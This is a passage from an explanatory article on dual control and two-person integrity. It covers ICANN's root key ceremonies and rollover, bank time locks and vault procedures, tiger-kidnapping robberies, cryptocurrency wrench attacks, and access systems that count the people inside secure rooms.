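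Extra holders don't help if they all depend on the same lock and it fails. On February 11, 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff were about to upgrade the lock on one of the safes. The lock indicated the combination was correct, but the bolt did not move. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) states that the material inside was not at risk.

Davies recounts that the staff first had to consider whether the controller had misdialed, since the lock is tricky to operate and makes people wait longer after each failed attempt. A locksmith then drilled for about 20 hours over two days, which set off the lock's defenses against burglars and made the job harder. The organizers worried that the Crypto Officers would have to fly home before the safe was open. The ceremony took place four days late. In ten years of ceremonies, ICANN had never needed the spare day it reserved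 after each one.

The pandemic disrupted the next ceremony, planned for April 23 in Culpeper. According to Domain Incite, the officers for El Segundo lived in Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and the eastern United States. Spreading them out had made collusion harder, but Davies called dispersal "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from such an emergency. The arithmetic above assumes that absences are independent, but a travel ban can keep all seven officers away at once.

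ICANN moved the ceremony to El Segundo, near its headquarters, after considering drilling the deposit boxes and even, as a last resort, leaving the root zone unsigned. Four of the seven officers for that site sent their keys to the deposit boxes to four different employees in the Los Angeles area. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* describes a plan with only seven people in the facility, all of whom worked for ICANN or its affiliate. The officers followed by video and could interrupt.

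That day, ICANN's own staff had everything they needed to use the key. The outsiders could watch and report a wrong step, but they could no longer prevent one by withholding a credential. ICANN's board had approved the plan a week earlier, and anyone could watch the stream, so the ceremony still met the aim of making misuse visible.

The group also signed nine months of keys instead of three, to avoid another ceremony in 2020. That reduced the risk of running out of signatures, but it meant storing some for months before anyone needed them. ICANN released them a quarter at a time. The current policy permits signing extra months in advance in an emergency if the executives of both ICANN's affiliate and Verisign approve.

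### Replacing the key

If ICANN discovered that someone had stolen the key, it would have to replace it. It has replaced the key only twice, both times as planned maintenance, the first in October 2018. A timeline from NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group, shows how the second replacement was delayed. ICANN wanted to make it in 2021, but the outside key holders could not travel in 2020 or 2021. It generated a new key in 2023, then abandoned it because the HSMs were reaching the end of their life. It generated another in April 2024 and published it in the root zone in January 2025, so that resolvers could add it to their trusted keys before it came into use.

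The new key began signing on October 11, 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned, although some systems were affected, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes two isolated problems. An administrator reported that older Ubuntu servers could no longer look up signed domains, which left email undelivered, and the owner of a home router found that its software had only the old key.

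Resolvers had 21 months to prepare for this change. Replacing a stolen key limits the damage, but ICANN would want to move much faster after a theft, and many more systems would probably fail because they did not yet have the new key.

The old key is still in the safes. ICANN plans to revoke it on January 11, 2027, which will tell resolvers to stop trusting it. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the key's deletion for a ceremony on April 29, 2027.

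## How do banks divide access to vaults and cash?

ICANN opens its safes a few times a year, but a bank opens its vault every working day, often with a small staff whom robbers can follow home. Banks therefore combine dual control with time locks, which keep the door shut until a set hour even if someone enters the right combination. Robbers then can't get in by forcing an employee to open the vault at night.

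### Why banks put clocks on their vaults

By 1867 combination locks were standard on safes, and burglars began to target the people who knew the combinations. A 1938 article in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, describes gangs who followed a bank official home, broke in after midnight and burned his feet with a lamp until he revealed the combination. The article was written too long after the events to be good evidence for the details, but the American lockmaker James Sargent described a similar threat at the time.

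Sargent first tried dual control. In his 1868 patent, two people hold the combinations to two locks on one door. Hagley, a museum in Delaware, has the patent model. He wrote that burglars sometimes forced the single holder of a combination to go to the bank and open the vault. Requiring two holders would make that harder and stop either from robbing the safe alone.

Seven years later he had decided two holders were not enough. In his patent *Improvement in time-locks* (1875), he wrote that burglars could force the holders to unlock the door, so such locks were "not a perfect safeguard against robbery". He replaced one of the two locks with a clock. The door opened only when the clock had run down and someone had worked the combination. Some earlier time locks had been the only lock on the door, so anyone could open it once the set time came.

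A stopped clock could shut the bank out of its own vault, so Sargent preferred to fit the time lock with two clock movements, either of which could release it. For security, both locks still had to open.

Time locks existed before Sargent made his. Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks* dates the first ones to 1831 or earlier. Blodgett, a federal judge in a later patent case, wrote that they had been well known since about 1847 but in general use only from about 1870. Bankers disliked time locks because they kept bankers out too. According to Invention & Technology, bankers changed their minds after robbers kidnapped several bank managers in the late 1860s, and Sargent's company then made the first time lock to sell well.

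A time lock can protect a bank's money without protecting its staff. In May 1875, robbers in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, took a banker's family hostage, but a time lock only a few days old kept the vault shut, and the robbers left without harming anyone. In 1876, robbers in Northfield, Minnesota, murdered the cashier Joseph Lee Heywood after he told them that the time lock prevented him from opening the safe. They believed him and didn't try the door, but OCC's *Attack on Northfield National Bank* reports that the safe was unlocked.

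### What each device adds

The simplest way to divide access is to split one combination between two people, but knowing either half makes the rest much easier to guess. The Papers Past article estimated that trying every combination on a safe, at one a minute, would take 190 years. At that rate, an employee who already knew half of the numbers could finish in about a week.

A door with two separate locks avoids this weakness. Each employee knows one full combination and would still need up to 190 years to find the other. The bank also needs spare keys and a record of the combinations in case someone falls ill. These require the same protection as the originals, because an employee who could get at them alone wouldn't need a partner.

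A time lock protects against staff as well as robbers. Another inventor of the period intended his lock to keep out even a cashier who had the combination (patent on Google Patents). A time lock also limits guessing at the combination to hours when colleagues are likely to be around.

But whoever sets a time lock can weaken it. To keep a vault shut from six on Saturday evening until eight on Monday morning, an employee sets the lock for 38 hours. If the employee sets it for 8 hours instead, the vault can be opened at two on Sunday morning, when a thief with the combinations could work undisturbed. To prevent this, a design patented in 1876 put the controls for the opening hour behind a small locked door, with a hole through which someone else could wind the clock. In *Yale Lock Manuf'g Co. and Others v. Norwich Nat. Bank* (1881), a federal court in Connecticut ruled that this part of the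 design was too obvious to count as an invention. A bank can get much of the same protection by having a second officer check the setting.

Time locks are little help during the day, when the bank needs its cash. A time-delay lock starts its clock only when someone begins to open the safe. Herbert Stockwell of Los Angeles patented a version in 1915, and *Time-lock attachment* describes how a country bank might use it. Staff would take out enough cash for ordinary business in the morning and lock the reserve behind a half-hour delay. A cashier facing a robber could truthfully say that the safe would take half an hour to open. Customers who wanted a large sum would also have to wait, but Stockwell didn't think this was a great inconvenience. The patent offers no evidence from robberies, and a robber who decides to wait is a danger to everyone in the building.

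Many electronic locks also accept a duress code, such as the employee's usual code with the last digit changed. The lock responds normally, so the robber notices nothing, but it sends a silent alarm. This works best with a time delay, which gives the police time to arrive. It also depends on a frightened employee remembering a code they have probably never used.

Finally, a bank can limit the cash within reach. If each teller keeps only a small amount in a drawer, neither a robber at the counter nor a dishonest teller can take much. Of these measures, only this one still reduces the loss when every lock and every employee has failed.

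### A morning opening

In this example, a branch opens at nine, and the manager knows one vault combination while the head teller knows the other. The Federal Reserve's *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures* (1969) set out the first steps of an opening. *Internal Control Questionnaires/Verification Procedures* (2007), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, covers the handling of the vault. The times and the signal are illustrative.

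1. At 8:15 the manager unlocks the building and searches it alone while the head teller waits outside. The manager is alone in the branch but not with the cash, which is still behind two combinations and a clock. A robber hiding inside would catch only one of the two people needed to open the vault.
2. The manager raises a particular blind to show that the building is safe, and the others come in. If the blind stays down, the head teller calls the police.
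3. At 8:40 the time lock releases. The Federal Reserve wanted banks to open the vault as late as practicable before business hours.
4. The manager enters one combination while the head teller looks away, and then they swap. Both sign the vault register.
5. Each teller collects a cash drawer that nobody else can open, so any shortage points to one person. If a teller needs more from the reserve, two people take it out and count it.
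6. The manager and head teller lock the reserve again behind the time-delay lock.

In the evening the tellers return their cash, the manager sets the time lock, and a second officer checks the number of hours set. Somebody then walks through the branch to make sure all the cash is in the vault and nobody is hiding.

### Refilling a cash machine

A cash machine may be miles from the nearest branch, and its safe can hold far more than a teller's drawer. The Reserve Bank of India's *Security Measures for ATMs* (2019) allows banks to refill machines only if they use digital one-time combination locks, which need a new code for each opening. The central bank had already told banks in 2018 to use lockable cassettes and swap them at each refill, according to TaxTMI, an Indian legal information site. Before that, crews could top up a machine with loose notes on the spot.

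A refill with this equipment might go as follows:

1. At the cash center, two custodians open the vault together, count the notes into cassettes and lock them. The Reserve Bank's rules for contractors, reproduced in Seair's *Cash management activities of the banks*, require joint custody of the vault.
2. A crew of two signs for the cassettes but does not receive the keys to them.
3. At the machine, one crew member unlocks the outer cabinet. The other calls a control room, which confirms who is calling and from which machine, and issues a code that will open the safe once.
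4. The crew removes the old cassettes, still locked, puts in the full ones and closes the safe. Some locks then display a closing code, which the crew reads back to prove that the door is shut.
5. At the cash center, two people open the old cassettes and count what is left. If the crew loaded 2,000 notes and the machine recorded paying out 1,700, there should be 300.

Even if the two crew members conspire, they can't get back in that night, because neither has a code that still works. The arrangement resembles the withheld codes on nuclear weapons. The crew can still steal the cassettes on the way, but the theft would be obvious within hours.

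TaxTMI reports that Indian banks recorded 303 burglaries, robberies and thefts at cash machines in the year to March 2018 and 515 the year after, with losses rising from 112 million to 255 million rupees. Those figures include attacks by outsiders and end before the 2019 rule, so they can't show whether the new locks reduced theft by crews.

### What supervisors require

The main federal security rule for American banks, which comes from the Bank Protection Act of 1968, does not explicitly require dual control. The version for banks supervised by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), *Minimum Security Procedures* (2018), requires a bank to have an alarm, a secure space such as a vault or safe, and procedures for opening and closing. It mentions neither dual control nor time locks.

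The Federal Reserve's 1969 version was more specific. It called for new vault doors to have a combination lock and a time lock, and it required banks to keep cash to a reasonable minimum. A bank could still choose weaker equipment if it recorded its reasons and sent them to its regional Federal Reserve Bank.

Regulators address dual control mainly through examinations. FDIC's *Other Assets and Liabilities* (2018), a set of procedures for examiners, covers dual control when staff open and close the vault, handle spare keys and combinations, or send and receive cash. It also has examiners check that two employees open the bags customers leave in the night depository. But most of these checks are in an expanded list for banks where the examiner already has a concern. The core list has a more general question about joint custody, and examiners need not complete every item at every bank. If a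 branch's paperwork is in order, examiners might therefore go years without looking closely at how it opens its vault.

India enforces joint custody of cash with a financial penalty. Some commercial bank branches keep currency chests, stores of notes whose balances count toward the bank's account at the central bank. The Reserve Bank of India counts only cash that joint custodians hold and can freely use. Cash that is unlocked, under a single lock or out of view of the cameras doesn't count, and a bank that claims credit for it owes penal interest. Cash in a bin to which another official has added a third lock doesn't count either, presumably because the two custodians could no longer get at it. The penalty gives banks a reason to follow the rule even when no examiner is due.

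### How staff get around the rule

If the head teller is stuck in traffic, the easiest solution is to phone the manager and read out the combination. The branch opens on time, but from then on the manager can open the vault alone during working hours. A mechanical lock keeps no record of who dialed, and the head teller can sign the register on arrival. The OCC's questionnaire covers whether a bank changes its combinations periodically and whenever a custodian changes. These changes limit how long a shared combination is useful. Giving each custodian a deputy would remove much of the temptation to share.

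Staff may also sign for counts they did not witness. For example, one person may count the reserve while the other serves a customer, and then both initial the sheet. Theft can also go unnoticed when staff count straps instead of bills. If someone removes five bills from a packet of 100 twenty-dollar bills, only $1,900 remains, but the strap is still marked $2,000 and a colleague who counts only the straps will get the expected total. The FDIC therefore wants surprise counts that include every strapped packet.

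When the OCC's examiners count a bank's cash, they take control of all of it on arrival and seal the vault compartments until they have finished, so nobody can move money from one fund to hide a shortage in another. The employee responsible for the cash and the examiner must both stay until the count is complete, so each has a witness.

A third shortcut is to close the door but leave the dial on the last number, so that a small turn will open it again. An employee who expects to return soon may do this. Anyone who reaches the door can then open it alone, even if two people opened the vault properly that morning. Spinning the dial prevents this and takes a few seconds. A lock that resets itself whenever the door closes also prevents it.

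These habits leave little trace unless money goes missing, so it is hard to know how common they are. The Reserve Bank's list of cash that doesn't count suggests its inspectors have found single locks and open bins often enough to need a rule.

### Why banks also make people take leave

Dual control is meant to stop one person from taking money, and mandatory leave makes it harder to hide a theft that has already happened. An employee who has stolen from the reserve may have to disguise the shortage at every count, and a replacement who doesn't know about the shortage will probably find it.

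In its *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (2025), the Federal Reserve expects employees in sensitive positions to be away for at least two consecutive weeks. Someone else must do their daily work during that time. The bank must also cut off their remote access and stop colleagues from carrying out their instructions, since an embezzler could otherwise keep up the deception while away.

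An employee's absence can also reveal that a combination has been shared. If the head teller is on leave, nobody has taken over the head teller's combination, and the vault still opens every morning, the manager must know both combinations.

Some banks, especially small ones, may rotate assignments instead of requiring leave. Rotation lets a new person notice old irregularities and breaks up pairs who might have learned to cover for each other. It does not replace dual control, because a bank could change its vault teller every month and still leave each one alone with the cash. Rotation also spreads knowledge of the combinations, so unless the bank changes them with each new assignment, an employee who has served in both roles can open the vault alone.

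## What happens when the people who hold the keys are threatened?

Mandatory leave and rotation help a bank catch employees who choose to steal, but they don't help when criminals coerce an honest employee. In a tiger kidnapping, criminals take hostages, usually relatives, to force an employee to help in a robbery. The name refers to the way a gang stalks its victims beforehand.

A thief who needs a willing accomplice has to ask someone, who may refuse and call the police. A gang that takes hostages can use threats instead, and two employees who would never agree to steal may both obey, with neither stopping the other. Vetting doesn't help, because it looks for debts, grievances and instability, and an employee with none of these may still have a spouse and children whom the gang can threaten.

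Coerced thefts rarely stay secret for long, because the victims normally report them once any hostages are safe. Coercion therefore suits thieves who need only a few hours' head start, such as a gang stealing cash.

### Northern Bank, Belfast, 2004

On Sunday, December 19, 2004, armed men took over the homes of two keyholders who worked the late shift at Northern Bank's cash center in Belfast. The Irish Times' *Northern Bank accused changed rota, trial hears* gives the prosecution's account. Men dressed as police got into Kevin McMullan's house by telling him that a relative had been in an accident. They drove his wife away and threatened to kill her if he disobeyed. They knew that he had attended a lecture on kidnapping the week before, and they told him to forget it. Other men held his colleague Chris Ward's parents, brother and brother's girlfriend.

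On Monday both keyholders went to work carrying phones from the gang. The Associated Press's *$42 Million Bank Robbery in Northern Ireland* describes a trial run in which one of them carried a gym bag with more than $2 million out to a man in a cap and scarf. When no police came, the gang sent a van. The keyholders entered the codes for two doors and loaded the van twice, and no robber went inside. The gang took about £26.5 million, and police learned of the robbery about three hours after the van left.

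Because there were two keyholders, the gang had to control people from two homes instead of one, seven in all. Once it had both families, the second keyholder was just another person to load cash. The Irish Examiner's *'Robbing a bank not like the movies', Northern Bank trial told* reports McMullan's evidence that "you just need to take someone's wife away from them" and that it was easy to get the money, disguised as rubbish, past the building's security guards.

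It may also have been easy to find out who had the keys. A defense lawyer said a rota was on the inside of a door, where 35 or 40 staff, as well as cleaners, guards and delivery workers, could see it, according to The Irish Times' *Northern Bank had security failures, trial told*. He also said a panic button was not connected. He was defending Ward, whom prosecutors had accused of being the gang's inside man. They later dropped the charges, according to The Irish Times' *Northern Bank robbery case collapses in Belfast*.

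A working panic button might not have helped. The two men spent about eight hours at work, mostly out of the gang's sight, and could probably have called the police, but the gang had threatened to kill their families. A better safeguard would have been a control room in another city, with its own list of scheduled collections and sole power to open the vehicle entrance. Its staff would have had no reason to admit an unexpected van, and the gang would have had no hostages to use against them.

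### Securitas, Tonbridge, 2006

The gang that robbed the Securitas cash depot in Tonbridge, Kent, needed to abduct only one family. Judd (2008) reports in *Five men convicted of £53m heist* that two men posing as police stopped the manager, Colin Dixon, on his way home on February 21, 2006. They then went to his home, told his wife he had been in an accident, and took her and their child.

In the early hours Dixon arrived at the depot with a robber dressed as a policeman. The control-room operator had been in the job for four months. KentOnline's *Securitas depot worker* (2007) reports that he let them both in because he assumed something had happened elsewhere on the site, and only then saw the gun. The rest of the gang followed and tied up 14 workers. In 66 minutes they loaded £52,996,760 into a lorry. The gang left the rest of the money because the lorry was full, according to KentOnline's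 *Securitas raiders 'left £154m behind at depot'* (2007). Dixon waited half an hour before raising the alarm because he feared the robbers might come back. In February 2026 Kent Police said more than £30 million was still missing.

The depot relied on an operator to decide whom to let in. This was a form of two-person control, because the manager couldn't open the entrance from outside. But a new employee is unlikely to turn away the boss, especially when a policeman is standing next to him. The gang controlled three people through the kidnapping and another 14 at gunpoint once it was inside, so having more staff in the building only gave it more hostages.

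If the rules had required someone at another site to approve every unscheduled night visit, the operator would have had a reason to keep the door shut, and the approver would have been out of range of the gang's guns. Refusing would still have been dangerous, because Dixon's wife and child were in the gang's lorry.

### Bank of Ireland, Dublin, 2009

On the night of February 26, 2009, a gang broke into the home of Shane Travers, a 24-year-old Bank of Ireland employee, and took his partner, her mother and a five-year-old boy hostage. In the morning Travers drove to the bank's premises at College Green. McKittrick (2009), in *Gang escapes with £6m after family’s ‘tiger kidnap’ ordeal*, reports that he filled four laundry bags with cash in 15 minutes. He handed the money to the gang at a railway station. RTÉ (2010), covering a later sentencing, gives the total as more than €7.5 million; most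 reports say €7.6 million.

The gang physically controlled four people, but it also needed Travers's colleagues to stay silent. McKittrick wrote the next day that apparently nobody had challenged Travers. Days later, The Irish Times reported that the gang had photographed his colleagues and their homes, and had made him show them the pictures so that they wouldn't raise the alarm until he had left.

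The bank was supposed to tell the police before any ransom left the building, but it appears to have taken more than two hours to do so, according to the Irish Examiner's *Ahern ‘concerned’ over delay in notifying gardaí about tiger raid*. An earlier call might not have kept the cash in the vault, but the justice minister pointed out that police could have set up checkpoints sooner. To stop the money from leaving, the bank would have needed someone at another location, preferably someone whose home the gang had not photographed, to control the release of large sums.

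### Attacks on owners of cryptocurrency

Whoever knows the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet can usually empty it from home at any hour, and nobody can reverse the transfer. A wealthy owner may therefore be as useful to a gang as a bank manager, but lacks the manager's guards and colleagues. The industry calls violence or threats used to obtain cryptocurrency "wrench attacks". In January 2025 kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of the wallet maker Ledger, and commandos freed him after two days.

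Jameson Lopp, an early Bitcoin user who was the target of an extortion attempt, keeps a running list of physical attacks. When Fortune (2025) cited it, the list had 18 attacks in 2023, 24 in 2024 and eight in January 2025 alone. The *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report*, by the security company CertiK, found 72 in 2025, 75 percent more than the year before. That implies about 41 in 2024, compared with Lopp's 24. It is safer to compare each series only with itself, because putting Lopp's 2024 figure next to CertiK's 2025 figure would make attacks seem to triple.

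CertiK's count of wrench attacks rose again in 2026, to 52 in the first half of the year from 39 in the same period of 2025 (The Record, *'Wrench' attacks against crypto holders appear to be on the rise*, 2026). Home invasions rose from one to 20 and kidnappings from 12 to 16 (CertiK, 2026). France accounted for 33 of the 52 attacks (The Block, *Crypto 'wrench attacks' persist as total climbs to 52*, 2026), but the French interior ministry had reportedly already identified 41 there by the spring (CryptoSlate, *IRL crypto threats*, 2026). Either CertiK misses many cases or the ministry uses a broader definition. Some victims never report an attack, so all of these figures are probably too low.

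An owner can set up a cryptocurrency wallet that needs two of three keys, but one person can still hold two of them. Someone who keeps two keys at home is protected against losing one, but not against an intruder. If a business partner has the second key, attackers can hold the owner hostage and demand that the partner sign too. A custodian in another city that waits a day before signing would be a stronger barrier, as long as it is willing to refuse to sign.

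Counts of attacks can't show how well shared-key arrangements work, because they leave out any attacks the arrangements deterred.

### How many households must a gang seize?

One way to measure how well a rule resists coercion is to count the households a gang must hold hostage at the same time. The gangs had to hold two in Belfast and one each in Kent and Dublin.

Each additional household raises the risk that somebody will notice. In Belfast the gang had Ward's family contact people who might miss them on the Monday. Suppose a gang has a 90 percent chance of holding any one household without raising an alarm, and the households don't affect one another. Its chance of avoiding an alarm is 81 percent with two households (0.9 × 0.9), 73 percent with three and 59 percent with five.

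The gang also has to know which households to choose. Suppose a bank has ten keyholders, all of whom live separately, and needs two of them to open the vault. A gang that has seen the rota can seize the right two families. If the bank instead draws two names at random after everyone has arrived at work, there are 45 possible pairs, so a gang that seized two families overnight has a 1 in 45 chance of having the right ones.

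| Households seized, out of ten | Chance that both keyholders are under threat | Chance that at least one is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 2% | 38% |
| 4 | 13% | 67% |
| 6 | 33% | 87% |
| 8 | 62% | 98% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

The last column matters if one threatened keyholder can persuade the other to cooperate. Most people would find it hard to refuse a colleague whose child is being held at gunpoint. The random draw is a strong defense only if the second keyholder will refuse or call for help, and a bank can't be sure of that in advance.

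Spreading keyholders across countries makes a gang's job harder, because holding their families hostage in three countries takes three teams acting at once. The outside officers for the internet's root key are spread out this way. But a gang could ignore them and threaten four members of ICANN's staff, who could drill open the officers' boxes. Security therefore depends on the smallest group that can get in by any route, including the emergency one.

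### Which defenses work against coercion?

Time locks did little to stop the robberies in Belfast and Dublin, because the gangs held the employees' families overnight and sent the employees to work. A time lock can rule out a robbery at three in the morning, but it may also mean that hostages are held longer. The Tonbridge depot operated around the clock, so it had no closed hours for a time lock to protect.

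A delay helps only if somebody has called the police. A half-hour delay would have increased the time Travers needed to fill his bags from 15 minutes to 45. But the gang in Belfast waited all day, so another half hour would have made no difference.

Duress codes and panic buttons leave the decision to call for help with the person who has the most to lose. Police in Northern Ireland try to make that decision easier by promising not to arrive at a victim's house with sirens on. The Irish Examiner's *Heist similar to Northern Bank robbery* reports that banks in the Republic of Ireland tell staff to raise the alarm as soon as they are separated from the gang. The bank must then call the police before the money leaves, which passes the decision to someone whose family is probably safe. Banks don't always manage this. In one case, a gang held the housemate of an employee of the Irish bank AIB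 and got €200,000. The Irish Times' *€200,000 stolen as housemate of bank worker held hostage* reports that it was unclear whether anyone had contacted the police before the gang freed the housemate.

Keeping keyholders' names secret takes little effort, but a rota posted on a door reveals them. CertiK advises owners of cryptocurrency to limit public information that links their identity, location and holdings. But colleagues will always know a good deal. The Tonbridge gang's inside man filmed the depot with a camera in his belt within two months of starting work there. ICANN can't rely on secrecy at all, since it streams its ceremonies.

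Limiting the value within reach reduces the potential loss and perhaps the temptation. The Tonbridge depot held about £207 million that night, and only the size of the lorry limited what the gang took. The Irish Times' *Man gets 10 years for kidnapping and robbery* reports that in October 2009 another gang held a Bank of Ireland official's husband and two small children and got nearly €250,000. That was about a thirtieth of the College Green haul, but it was still enough to attract a gang, and the family's ordeal was no lighter.

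Families can also learn to be careful at the door. In both Belfast and Kent, men posing as police came with a story about an accident, and calling the real police before opening the door might have exposed them. A call would not have stopped the masked men who burst into the Kildare house where Travers was. Training can also fail under stress. Dixon had instructions to stay in his car if police stopped him, but he got out.

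Requiring approval from a remote site seems the strongest of these defenses, because the people the gang can reach cannot open the vault on their own. The approver must have the authority to refuse and must not rely on the threatened employee's word that all is well. It would be better still if the approver could not authorize unscheduled openings, because then a plea for a hostage's life could not get the vault opened.

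Remote approval protects the hostages only if the gang knows about it beforehand and believes it. In Northfield, telling the robbers about the time lock did not save the cashier. A bank that uses remote approval should therefore advertise it but keep the approvers' names and location secret.

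## How can a door enforce the presence of two people?

To enforce dual occupancy, an access system has to keep a running count of the people inside. It allows zero, or two or more, and treats a count of one as an error. A remote approver can decide whether a door should open, but may not know how many people walk through it or whether one of them leaves later.

People pass through most secure entrances one at a time, so the system has to allow one person to be alone inside briefly. For factories that make payment cards, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Card Production and Provisioning Physical Security Requirements* (2016) set the limit at one minute, after which an alarm must go off.

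### The permitted states

Suppose a server room has one ordinary entrance, with badge readers on both sides, and a separate emergency exit. The table shows one way to program the system. The one-minute limit comes from the card industry, and the 30-second window for badges is an example.

| Event | Count before | What the system does | Count after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 0 | Waits for two valid badges within 30 seconds, turns off the motion alarm and admits both people one at a time. The one-minute timer runs until the second is inside. | 2 |
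| Failed second badge | 0 | Keeps the door locked, cancels the request after 30 seconds and records the failure. | 0 |
| Second person badges but stays outside | 0 | Sounds an alarm when the minute runs out. | 1 (violation) |
| Later entry | 2 | Admits one person on one valid badge. | 3 |
| Exit of one of three | 3 | Lets the person out if the remaining two are a permitted pair. | 2 |
| Exit of one of two | 2 | Keeps the ordinary exit shut until both have badged, then gives them a minute to leave. Turns the motion alarm back on. | 0 |
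| One of two leaves by the emergency exit | 2 | Lets the person out and sounds an alarm at once. | 1 (violation) |

The one-minute allowance is a weakness because plugging in a small device takes seconds. If staff open and empty the room six times a day, someone could be alone in it twelve times, for up to a minute each time. A shorter timer would reduce the risk but cause more false alarms when people fumble with their badges. The operator could also check the records for anyone who regularly uses most of the minute.

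When one of three people leaves, the system has to check who remains as well as how many. If two engineers are escorting a visitor and one engineer leaves, two people are still in the room, but only one is authorized. Under the card rules, only authorized employees count, so a visitor can't serve as the second person.

### What each part of the system does

An operator may also want to rule out certain pairs of employees. At the root key facility, two Ceremony Administrators can't enter without a witness. Similar rules can prevent two people from the same team, or an engineer and their direct subordinate, from being alone in the room together. The software has to check the pairing every time someone leaves, because a permitted group of three can shrink to a forbidden pair.

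Anti-passback is a software rule that rejects a badge at the entrance if its last recorded use was an entry. Without it, someone could go in, hand the badge back through the door, and let a colleague enter with it. The rule also catches people who leave without badging out, because the reader will reject their badge the next time they try to enter.

If one of three people slips out behind a colleague who has badged out, the system still counts two people inside when only one remains, and no alarm sounds. An undercount is less dangerous because it usually causes only a false alarm. Guards who reset a rejected badge should therefore find out how the error happened before they correct the record.

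Even with anti-passback, a thief carrying two badges could present both at an ordinary door and walk through once. An entry vestibule, or mantrap, makes this much harder. It is a small space between two interlocking doors that lets one person through at a time. If the system adds to the count only when somebody has passed through, the thief enters on one badge and is counted once. To use the other badge, the thief would have to leave without being recorded and come in again.

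The PCI Security Standards Council required this kind of counting. Factories had to use an air lock or security turnstile, and the record could change only after a person had passed all the way through. Thiergart and colleagues also want vestibules at every entrance and exit of a Red Zone, the hardened area around protected AI systems, with sensors that detect someone following close behind.

People-counting sensors provide a check that doesn't depend on badges. An overhead sensor can count the people who cross a threshold, and the system can raise an alarm if the total differs from the badge count. A motion detector is cheaper and can show that someone is in a supposedly empty room, but it can't reliably tell one person from two.

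Server racks and cages can have their own locks. The Secure Controls Framework lists high-security cages among the places that should require two people to enter. An electronic handle on a rack might release only after two people present their credentials within ten seconds of each other. This brings both people to the same rack, which a lock on the room door can't do.

Like other forms of dual control, a rack lock doesn't stop one person from walking away after the door opens. The operator could have the rack sound an alarm unless both people badge again every few minutes while it is open. The side panels also need protection, because a thief with a screwdriver may be able to remove one and bypass the lock.

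### Inside a card factory

Card factories hold blank cards, chips, customers' data and cryptographic keys, all valuable to a counterfeiter. The council calls the places where factories store or process these things high security areas. Any occupied room in such an area had to contain at least two authorized employees, and the access system had to enforce this.

These details come from version 2.0 of the rules, published in December 2016. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Card Production Errata, AOCs, ROCs, and FAQ* (2022) set that version's retirement for January 1, 2023, in favor of version 3.0.1. Version 3.0 had made significant changes, so the older figures may no longer apply. Version 3.0.1 was still the published version in early 2026, when the council asked the industry whether the rules needed revision, according to its *Read Me First* (2026).

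Under version 2.0, the system had to arm the alarm each time the last person left. Motion detectors covered every room, including those where no production took place. Any movement while the count was zero set off a local siren and sent a silent signal to the security control room. After working hours, the system also had to alert the police or an outside security company.

The factory had to build its walls and ceilings so that nobody could bypass the count through a false ceiling or under a raised floor. Many server rooms carry the same risk because they have raised floors for cables and cooling.

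Staff and suppliers could pass materials through a goods-tools trap, a small room with two doors. After someone put a package inside and closed the outer door, the inner door could open only if a motion detector found nobody there. Otherwise a person could have entered with the deliveries without using a badge.

The guards' control room had to be outside the high security area, to keep the guards independent of the production staff. Its motion detector also sounded an alarm if someone was registered inside but nothing moved for 15 minutes, which could reveal a guard who had collapsed, fallen asleep or left without badging out. This applied even when only one guard was registered, so the person watching for lone employees might also be alone.

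#### What counts as a room?

A factory could try to avoid the two-person minimum by claiming that a small space was not a room. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI Card Production Physical Security Requirements Technical FAQs for v1.1* (2016) dealt with several such cases:

- A glass-walled office was a room, because glass lets people see in but still restricts access.
- An area behind clear curtains was not a room, but an opaque curtain across the entrance made it one.
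- A stairwell without doors was not a room.
- A closet was not a room if nobody could physically get into it.

If a room couldn't meet the rules, the factory could close it off, merge it with a larger room or remove its door. Removing a door is much cheaper than installing another counting system, and colleagues can see and reach each other more easily.

The council also banned toilets inside the high security area unless local law required them, so that no one could be in a room there unobserved. Where the law required a toilet, a camera had to cover its entrance. Employees therefore usually had to leave the area to use one, and in a team of two, both would have to leave.

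Version 2.0 may have left a gap between the outer entrance and the inner rooms. It required anti-passback and a minimum of two people for inner rooms, but not an air lock or turnstile. An employee with a borrowed badge might therefore present both badges at an inner door and go in alone. The system would count two people in the room while the badge's owner was still in the outer area, though the cameras might show what had happened.

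The vault had a stricter rule. Its main door needed two locking mechanisms, such as a combination and a biometric reader, and had to prevent one person from opening it with someone else's credentials. During production hours, the main door could stay open if a locked inner grille met the same access rules as other rooms.

### How rules for intelligence facilities differ

US intelligence agencies handle some of their most sensitive material in sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs, built under the directive ICD 705. Version 1.5 of the technical specifications dates from March 2020, and NCSC's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) introduced version 1.5.1, which changed the chapter on spaces for personnel from close allies.

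Much of ODNI's *IC Tech Specs for Const and Mgmt of SCIFs* is about keeping outsiders from getting in, listening or planting devices. Its rules for temporary facilities in the field require cleared personnel to be present continuously if secret material is outside its containers. One cleared person with a list of names controls the only entrance. These rules don't set a minimum of two people.

A US defense checklist for rooms that hold classified material is more explicit. Someone must normally watch the entrance during working hours, in person or by camera. According to STIG Viewer's *V 245808* (2026), an automated entry system can replace the watcher if it meets certain criteria and at least one cleared person is always in the room. The checklist therefore allows an employee to be alone in the room, which would set off the alarm in a card factory.

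The difference makes sense if the main concern is an intruder, since one trusted person can challenge a stranger. But one trusted person offers little protection if that person is the thief. Thiergart and colleagues base their Red Zones on ICD 705 but add two-person integrity. A company that already has a SCIF would have strong walls and alarms but might still need to install a system that counts people.

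### Fire, power failure and medical emergencies

An emergency exit has to open for one person, without a badge or a colleague's consent, so that nobody is trapped in a fire. The system can only report that someone has used it. The US military's guide specification for electronic security, on the building-design site WBDG, calls for alarmed emergency exits to have a mechanical panic bar that works without electricity and sets off an intrusion alarm when pushed.

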